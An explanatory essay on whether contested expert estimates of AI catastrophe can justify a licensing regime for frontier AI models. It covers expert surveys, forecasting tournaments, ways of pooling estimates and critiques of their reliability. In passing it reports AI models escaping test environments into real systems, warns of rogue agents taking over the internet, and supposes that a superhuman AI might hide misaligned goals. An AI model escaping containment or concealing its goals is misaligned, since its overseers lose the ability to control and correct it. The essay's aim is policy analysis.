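# Whether disputed estimates of AI catastrophe can justify mandatory approval of AI models

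## What an approval regime is and how the dispute over it is built

An approval regime, also called licensing, forbids an activity until a public authority has given permission. In the United States, for example, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the trial results and judged the drug safe and effective, and the company has to supply the evidence. Some people want a similar rule for the most capable AI models, called "frontier" models, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. One prominent argument for it starts from catastrophe estimates, which are stated probabilities that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Experts disagree widely about those probabilities, and the dispute is over whether such contested estimates can justify mandatory approval.

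### Approval and the lighter alternatives

A disclosure rule lets a company release what it likes, provided that it publishes certain information. Several American states have adopted such rules for AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents so that outsiders can see risks as they emerge. Liability law makes a company pay for the harm it causes, without requiring anything in advance, in the hope that the prospect of paying will make it careful. A power of withdrawal lets an authority order a product off the market after it has turned out to be dangerous, as when a regulator recalls a car.

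If the authority does nothing, a developer can release its model under disclosure, liability or recall rules, but not under an approval regime. Approval also shifts the burden of proof, because the developer has to show that its model is safe enough, while a regulator ordering a recall has to show that the model is not. Liability and recall also depend on someone surviving to sue or order the recall, which is one reason why concern about extinction leads people to favor rules that apply earlier.

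It can be hard to tell whether an actual proposal would create an approval regime. Amodei wants independent testers to examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that would speed up the other three. The government could then "block or deter deployment" of a model that presents unacceptable risks. He patterns this on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. But his outline doesn't specify whether a developer must wait for the government's decision before releasing a model. If it must, the proposal is an approval regime; if it may release the model while officials deliberate, the proposal is compulsory testing with a government veto.

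Proposals also differ in which activity they would restrict. Drug law mostly controls sale, but an AI model can do damage while its maker is still testing it. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) recounts in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. A rule that applies only from release would come too late for such cases. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), called for "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

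### What a probability of catastrophe is

Every figure for the probability of extinction by AI is a credence, which is a probability that expresses how strongly a person believes something. An engineer's report that 1% of a certain make of pump fails each year is instead a frequency, and anyone who doubts it can count the pumps again. Extinction figures can't be checked this way, because nobody can count past civilisations that built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) and see what share of them died out.

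Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him telling CNN that anyone giving such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". That alone does not make an estimate useless. A surgeon facing an unfamiliar case still has to decide whether to operate, and will decide better with some sense of the odds than with none.

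Catastrophe estimates are informally called "p(doom)", but people mean different things by doom. Some mean that everyone dies. Others, as Scribner points out, include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Surveys often use a combined outcome that counts either extinction or disempowerment, meaning that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Estimates also cover different periods, so two people who both say 10% may not agree, since one may mean within a decade and the other at any time in the future.

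Decision theorists reserve the word "risk" for situations in which the probabilities are known, as in roulette, or nearly known, as in life insurance. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on a single set of probabilities, and nobody has strong grounds for preferring one set to the others. AI catastrophe looks much more like deep uncertainty. Scribner's examples of estimates range from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who has said 99.99%, to Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who thinks doom "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a figure of 10% inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. A calculation gives the same result whether its 10% comes from such an estimate or from a fair ten-sided die. Much of the dispute is over whether a legislature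 should also treat the two alike.

### From a probability to a decision

Expected value is the standard way of getting from probabilities to a choice. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a town faces a 2% chance of a flood that would do $100 million of damage. Its expected loss is 0.02 × $100 million, or $2 million. A barrier that lowers the chance to 1% would reduce the expected loss by $1 million, so it is worth building if it costs $600,000.

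Now put the same barrier in a bad spot, where it cuts the chance only from 2% to 1.7%. It still costs $600,000 and saves $300,000. The flood is as likely and as destructive as it was before, and yet the town should keep its money. What matters is the risk reduction, the amount by which a policy lowers the probability of disaster. In symbols, a policy pays when

$$\Delta p \times L > C,$$

where $\Delta p$ is the risk reduction, $L$ the size of the loss and $C$ the cost of the policy. A catastrophe estimate supplies none of these three quantities. It gives the probability from which $\Delta p$ has to come, and so sets a ceiling on it: a policy cannot remove more risk than there is.

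This formula is problematic for extinction, because if $L$ is large enough, even a tiny $\Delta p$ outweighs any cost that a government could plausibly impose. Philosophers call a view "fanaticism" if it holds that, for any certain good, a tiny chance of a large enough good is better. Critics of AI licensing suspect that its supporters are relying on a similar view.

### September 2026

Estimates like Hinton's had circulated among AI researchers for years before most politicians noticed them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but it did not call for a slowdown.

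On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to get an AI system to pursue what people actually want), publicly backed him. Hubinger wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put his own estimate of the risk at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His estimate concerns future systems; he called the danger from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill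 All Humans'?*.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within about a day. Hubinger's estimate was fairly ordinary by the standards of the field. Elon Musk had given estimates as high as 20%, and Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". But the post reached a new audience, which interpreted the figure differently. Axios compared it to Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe.

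On 12 September, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown in AI development. His essay warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be terrible but far short of extinction, so this warning should be kept separate from warnings of extinction. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed with him the same day. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, then asked for a national law that would require testing and carry "the power to block the most advanced models that prove to be unsafe". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

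Four days later a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders about "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter, which calls for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. The groups put no percentage on the risks and argue from the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. In Congress, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and proposed to ban superintelligence (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). By the end of the month, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

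### The argument as a chain

The route from a figure like Hubinger's to an approval regime has five links:

1. Experts give an estimate: informed people put the probability of an AI catastrophe at several per cent or more.
2. The estimate deserves weight, even though it is a credence and nobody can check it against a record.
3. The stakes make it decisive: with extinction as the possible loss, a probability of that size is reason enough to act.
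4. Approval lowers the risk by enough to repay its cost.
5. A legislature may act on all this although experts disagree.

The argument fails if any link fails, but that would not refute other arguments for approval. Amodei's June essay relies mainly on the hacking abilities that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had already shown, and the September letter to the Senate uses no probabilities.

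Objections to AI licensing target different claims, though they are often grouped together as scepticism about doom. Some people doubt that any expert estimate exists, because a few quotable insiders don't represent a profession and LeCun's view is far from Hubinger's. Others doubt the insiders' sincerity. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports the critics' charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite rules that suit dominant firms. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing at the time. Coxon replied that executives tone down their fears for the press and express them in private. If the critics are right, the published figures don't reflect what the insiders believe, and the first link in the argument fails.

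One can also accept that the experts mean what they say but deny that their belief is evidence of much. Hinton's "wild guess" remark suggests this view, as does Axios's comment that the warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise", although Axios still wanted members of Congress to hear them. This objection is to the second link, and it would still apply if every AI researcher answered 10% in a survey.

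The comparison with Pascal's wager targets the role of the stakes. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to live as a believer, however much one doubts that God exists. Critics say the case for licensing works the same way, because once extinction is a possible outcome, the probability hardly matters and almost any invented number would lead to the same conclusion. Defenders reply that one in ten is not a tiny probability, and that almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

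Many objections concern the fourth link, the claim that approval would reduce the risk without excessive drawbacks, rather than the estimate. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of Coxon's resignation, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." On this view, an American rule would give a rival the lead without reducing the danger. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and notes that a drug candidate typically needs seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. His complaint about that delay concerns medicine, but a critic can apply it to AI, where he expects transformative systems within a year or two if present trends hold.

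Approval may also reduce competition. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers and security teams to handle certification, but most start-ups and open-source developers do not, so critics quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) fear rules that entrench the biggest companies. Another objection concerns safety. Pachocki, who favours slowing down, thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them as a defence against other AI. If he is right about that need, an approval process that held back a well-behaved model could in some cases raise the risk, making $\Delta p$ negative.

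The last link concerns authority. Someone might accept the other four and still object that a legislature should not impose one disputed camp's beliefs on everyone, especially when many of its members work for the AI companies concerned. On legal grounds, critics argue that a court should require firmer evidence before the state forbids an activity. On democratic grounds, they ask why AI researchers' probability estimates should count for more than those of the voters who would live with both the rule and the risk. Defenders of mandatory approval reply that lawmakers have never had to wait for scientists to agree.

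## What the expert surveys found and how far the experts disagree

The argument's first premise, that informed people see a risk of several per cent or more, is roughly true of AI researchers. In the largest surveys, the median researcher gives a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. People who work on the danger professionally give much higher figures. Superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, have given much lower ones. Answers within one group often differ more than the medians of different groups do, so a headline such as "experts see a 5% risk" leaves out most of the disagreement.

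### What AI researchers answer

In the most recent survey of AI researchers, more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, as Sandle (2026) reported in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This result concerns policy and can't stand in for an estimate of extinction risk, because a researcher may want a slowdown to protect jobs or elections and still think extinction absurd. Tech Brew (2025) had earlier reported that four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% supported it. Those respondents answered a different question, so the two results don't show a trend.

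The main source of experts' probability estimates is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results came out only in 2026, and the blogger Scott Alexander gives the main figures in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). The 1,580 respondents had presented papers at big AI conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted safety research to be prioritised more. Alexander thinks the numbers would probably be higher today.

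In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents already gave at least 10% in 2023, depending on the wording of the question. The 2024 figure of over half could therefore mean a large rise or almost none. Comparing it with the best-known 2023 figure, a median of 5%, is not enough to show that worry doubled within a year.

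Most of the arguments about method concern the 2023 round. In October 2023 the team wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 took part. The team asked about extinction twice. First, respondents had to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (machines that outperform people at every task) will exist, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each respondent got one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment, chosen at random. One had no time limit, another covered the next 100 years, and the third covered only cases where the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

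The median was 5% for every question except the last, about loss of control, where it was 10%. This is odd because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could wipe people out, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Different people answered the different versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the result suggests that these numbers are too imprecise for the difference between 5% and 10% to mean much.

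Grace and her co-authors report that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and concluded, in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that extinction is not what worries them. The team let researchers describe their concerns in their own words, then sorted thousands of answers by hand. The concerns were varied and mostly close to everyday life. These findings are compatible with Grace's survey, because a researcher may think first of misinformation when asked an open question and still give extinction 5% when asked for its probability. The London survey is better evidence of what researchers worry about, but an expected-value argument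 needs their estimates of how likely the worst case is, and Grace's survey is better evidence of those.

### Specialists and forecasting panels

In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders of work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future) estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The lowest answer, 5%, was the same as the median answer from AI researchers in 2023.

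This result is unsurprising, because the organisers chose whom to invite and people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it. The 59 also include only attendees who agreed to make their answers public. They know the arguments better than almost anyone, but their median can't represent the whole field. They also didn't all have the same outcome in mind. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which that respondent thought need not make the future bad.

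*Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (University of Queensland, 2026) describes a larger study, in which the university's researchers and MIT FutureTech surveyed 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community. They used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer, see how the others answered, and may then revise. The experts judged each risk under two scenarios. *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (Axios, 2026) reports that even in the scenario with some mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks. MIT Sloan's examples of what the experts had in mind include AI-assisted hacking, AI-designed bioweapons and autonomous weapons. Such a catastrophe can be terrible without coming near extinction, so this 10% and the one in the 2024 researcher survey measure different things.

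The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use predictions, runs a standing panel that answers new questions every month or so. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 people as experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. In that wave, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public also answered.

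Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the panel forecast catastrophe, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. That would be over 800 million people. The panel did not give one probability for an AI catastrophe. It gave one for a world in which AI is still merely a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world in which AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's forecasts were:

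| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To get a single figure, a reader has to decide how likely each world is. Treating them as equally likely, and ignoring everything in between, gives about 6% by 2100. The panel's own weights are hard to use. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, first stated that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. A reader objected that this summary misreported the question, and the institute corrected the summary.

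The usual order of the groups is reversed for lesser disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that, by the end of 2050, some AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters can therefore expect AI to do serious harm while doubting that it will cause extinction.

In their written reasons, some of the panel's forecasters said they gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to provoke protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert also saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. To the extent that a low estimate already assumes government action, a legislature can't treat it as a reason not to act. High estimates are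 also ambiguous. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes people who think the world can't prevent catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. People in either group may answer 50%, but only the second group thinks a good law would help much.

### Why months of argument changed few minds

In 2022 the institute tested whether discussion would narrow the disagreement between the two sides. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October, just before ChatGPT appeared. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, which relays the results from *The Economist*, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance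 that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, defined in the tournament as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.1%.

Individual answers varied hugely around those medians. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Most of the 29 AI experts who answered gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty. For superforecasters and experts together, excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers still ranged from below one in a million to 37%.

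According to Hadshar's account, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write reasons that improved other people's forecasts. They worked first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at another team's arguments. Few of them changed their minds, and the institute notes in its announcement of the results that this was true even of the most active participants.

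Part of the explanation is that nothing could happen between June and October to prove either side wrong about 2100. In an ordinary forecasting contest, someone too confident about an election loses points when the votes are counted, and learns from it. Here the organisers could pay for accuracy only on short-range questions. On distant ones, they rewarded people for predicting other groups' answers, which gives a sceptic a reason to understand the worried experts but not to agree with them.

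The participants may also not have engaged deeply enough, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The "concerned" half, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical half, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their views of 2100. Again, neither side changed its views much. Learning the answer to one of the best cruxes they found would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point.

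The institute concluded that misunderstanding explained little of the gap. The two sides had similar expectations for the next few years, and both thought very powerful AI was likely by the end of the century, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics expected slow change that people would react to in time, and they wanted strong evidence before believing in anything as extreme as extinction. The concerned group thought building something more capable than humans was dangerous enough in itself that its safety should have to be proved.

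The two groups' estimates were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. That outcome is broader than extinction, so the sceptics had not necessarily accepted the concerned group's view of extinction risk. But the figures suggest that a good part of the dispute is about how fast things will go. If the sceptics are right about the pace, a legislature may have time to wait for more evidence.

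### Complaints about the researcher surveys

Grace's surveys have drawn more criticism than the tournament, probably because the 5% figure was so widely repeated. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of the 20,000 people invited to take the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He objected that the questions mentioned extinction without specifying how it would happen.

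Dietterich is right about the assumption in the question with five outcomes. An answer of 5% there means 5% if such machines arrive, so someone who doubts they will should give a lower overall figure. The other questions concern "future AI advances" or advanced AI systems without that condition, and their median answers were at least as high, so the assumption can't explain the 5%. Van Erven's complaint is stronger. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace concedes that it isn't clear what kind of terrible outcome respondents had in mind. Some wrote in dangers other than extinction, and she suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. A politician who cites "a 5% chance that everyone dies" therefore claims more than the survey found.

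The wording of a question can change experts' forecasts by decades. The 2023 respondents put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but on full automation of all occupations only by 2116. The two descriptions are so close that the answers ought to be similar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys. Grace responds by asking about the same thing in several ways and publishing all the answers. The answers about extinction, unlike those about dates, are roughly the same across wordings.

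Another possibility is that people write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". The tournament's organisers found evidence of this when they asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction from any cause. Those who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that a person who means one in a million but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would type 5. If the low answers reflected more careful thought, people who had thought about the subject a lot should also give lower figures than people who hadn't, but in her survey they gave similar or somewhat higher ones. According to Grace, 1-in-X questions have produced this effect only once so far. Nobody has tried them on her respondents,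 which would be an inexpensive way to test whether their answers would also fall.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that the survey left out the conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation and suspects that busy senior people generally do the same, which would skew the sample towards junior researchers. The 2023 round widened the pool from two publication venues to six and produced similar answers about extinction. That shows some stability across technical venues, but it is little evidence of how Mitchell's colleagues in AI ethics would have answered.

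About 15% of the people invited took part. Grace considers that normal for a mailing of this size, and notes that the London survey got 4%. Very few people dropped out after starting. She calculates that even if the least worried 5% had left before the end, and the least worried 5% of the remainder had skipped the last extinction question, the median would still be 5%. This kind of calculation can't account for the 85% who never answered, and if all of them would have said zero, the true median would be zero.

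So the defence has to rest on why people took part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team offered around $50 so that people without strong feelings would answer too. Extinction first came up on the third page. About 15% of those who opened the questions left without answering any, as Dietterich seems to have done, but most of them probably left before reaching that page. Women were about two-thirds as likely as average to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, though they made up only a tenth of the pool. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate reduced the survey's estimates of those risks.

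Grace's best evidence comes from the respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The survey's example of "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this." AI safety activists would be unlikely to choose either answer. The subgroup's median estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

This rules out the theory that a worried minority skewed the survey by responding in disproportionate numbers. But it also weakens the 5% as expert testimony. If people who have barely considered the question give the same median as their colleagues, that median reflects little expertise on the risk. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out any careful risk analysis, and Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates that should prompt more dedicated study. She defends them as proof that concern is common among AI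 researchers. They are good enough for that, but whether they are good enough to guide policy is a separate question.

Some critics also distrust the survey because part of its funding came from organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace answers that money for such work was easy to find, and that much of it went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. The questions and methods are public, so critics can check for slanted wording themselves, as Dietterich and van Erven did.

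### How pooling changes the answer

A legislator who wants a single number has to combine estimates that disagree, and the method of combining them can matter more than the choice of survey. Suppose five advisers put the probability of extinction at 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 5% and 25%. The last four figures are close to the medians for the superforecasters, the tournament's AI experts, the 2023 researchers and the summit's guests, respectively, although those groups did not all answer the same question.

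The mean of the five is 6.7% and the median 3%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds. One first turns each probability $p$ into odds, $o = p/(1-p)$, so that 25% becomes 1 to 3, or 0.333. Then one multiplies the odds together, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back:

$$\bar{o} = (o_1 \times o_2 \times o_3 \times o_4 \times o_5)^{1/5} \approx 0.0117, \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{\bar{o}}{1+\bar{o}} \approx 1.2\%.$$

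The highest of these answers is more than five times the lowest, and all come from the same five opinions. Leaving out one adviser changes them again:

| Estimates pooled | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 6.7% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Without the 0.01% | 8.4% | 4% | 3.7% |
| Without the 25% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

The mean suits a legislator who thinks that one of the five advisers is right but has no idea which. If she gives each a one-in-five chance of being right, her own estimate should be 6.7%. The most worried adviser accounts for five of those 6.7 points, so the estimate depends heavily on whether that person belongs on the panel. This is why it matters so much that the summit's guests were a selected group.

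The median doesn't depend on how high the highest estimate is, so the legislator would get 3% whether the top adviser answered 25% or 95%. This protects her against cranks and people who exaggerate for effect, but it also discards useful information if the top adviser knows something the others don't.

The geometric mean makes sense if all five advisers are judging the same evidence and their errors multiply, so that each is as likely to give odds ten times too low as ten times too high. It is sensitive to very small numbers, perhaps too sensitive. If the most sceptical adviser says 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the pooled figure drops from 1.2% to about 0.5%, while the arithmetic mean hardly changes. Few people can tell which of those two probabilities better matches their own belief. A single answer of exactly zero, which seven people gave in the tournament, makes the pooled figure zero.

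None of the three methods is right for every purpose, and a legislature that picks one is also deciding how much weight to give the experts with the highest and lowest estimates. In a cost-benefit calculation, the choice determines the most that any rule could reduce the risk, which is 6.7 percentage points using the mean and 1.2 using the geometric mean of the odds.

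## Whether the estimates are reliable enough to guide policy

The choice between a mean and a median matters only if the estimates contain some information about the risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the estimates contain almost none. They imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Anyone would ask for their evidence, and they want politicians to ask for it too when an AI researcher puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 10%.

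In "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: counting past cases, deriving the figure from a theory, or relying on the judgement of a forecaster with a good record. They argue that extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no theory to derive a figure from, and that nobody can check a forecaster's judgement about it. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't mind academics or companies making such forecasts, but they object to governments relying on them because a government has to justify its restrictions to the people it restricts.

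### Past cases and theories

An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the accident rate of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one. Choosing the class always requires judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that for car accidents a different choice might change the answer by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder in politics. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave superforecasters their name, noted that a Greek exit from the euro had no exact precedent but could be treated as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

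They argue that human extinction caused by AI is so much more unusual than a Greek exit that no reference class helps in estimating its probability. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. In their view, none of these can be used to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Even plentiful data may not support estimates of events far larger than any on record. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes a statistical curve that fits the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it to the entire human population. This gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years, which titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The curve fits attacks over three orders of magnitude, but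 the estimate requires extending it over another seven. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

Defenders of forecasting reply that governments already have to judge how likely events are when there are few precedents. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, and officials must still decide how likely a crisis is to turn nuclear. Forecasters can also do well on unusual events. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the combined estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics. Russia had attacked neighbours before, the forecasters could watch the troops gather,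 and they learned the outcome in ten weeks.

A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is a family of models based on the assumption that a machine as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of how dust darkens the sky, and the models don't address loss of control.

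A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out another difference. One can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes, then ask how much a deflection programme would lower it. AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger and companies already work on controlling their models, since customers want a product that does what they ask. Anyone who gives an estimate of 10% is therefore already assuming some safety work, but usually doesn't say how much. That is a serious gap for a legislature that wants to know how far a new rule would reduce the risk.

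### Splitting the risk into parts

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, thinks the critics gave up on precedents too early. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) divides extinction by AI into three parts: someone builds AI that is generally more capable than people, that AI fails to share human goals, and the species it displaces dies out. Each part has precedents. Machines already beat people at chess, Go and some kinds of aerial combat. AI systems have pursued the wrong goal, including one that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted the data because that was quicker. Other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet. Tokson says a forecaster can use such evidence to estimate the probability of each part, then multiply the three estimates.

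Tokson's historical argument is a good answer to the claim that the experts are making up their numbers, but it is less clear whether it produces a usable number. For example, a rise in the extinction rate is not the probability that one particular species dies out, and two people who accept all of Tokson's history could still put that probability at 5% and 80%.

Multiplying the three parts also increases the uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster puts each part at 30% but admits that any of them could be three times higher or three times lower. Multiplying her estimates gives 2.7%, but the true figure is 73% if all three should be three times higher, and 0.1% if all three should be three times lower. Independent errors would partly cancel, but a person's estimates of the three parts probably come from the same general outlook on technology, so the errors will tend to be in the same direction.

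Then there is the question of what each part assumes. The correct formula is

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B),$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because Trump had to survive six stages and Silver gave him a 50% chance at each. titotal thinks the likeliest mistake was to ignore how the stages were connected: a candidate who has survived four of them is probably stronger than anyone thought, and his chance at the fifth is well above 50%. With AI, the second factor has to be the chance of misaligned goals in a system that already outperforms people. Such a system might be much better at hiding its goals than the program that deleted the data, or much better at understanding what its makers wanted. Tokson's examples come from weaker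 systems and can't settle which.

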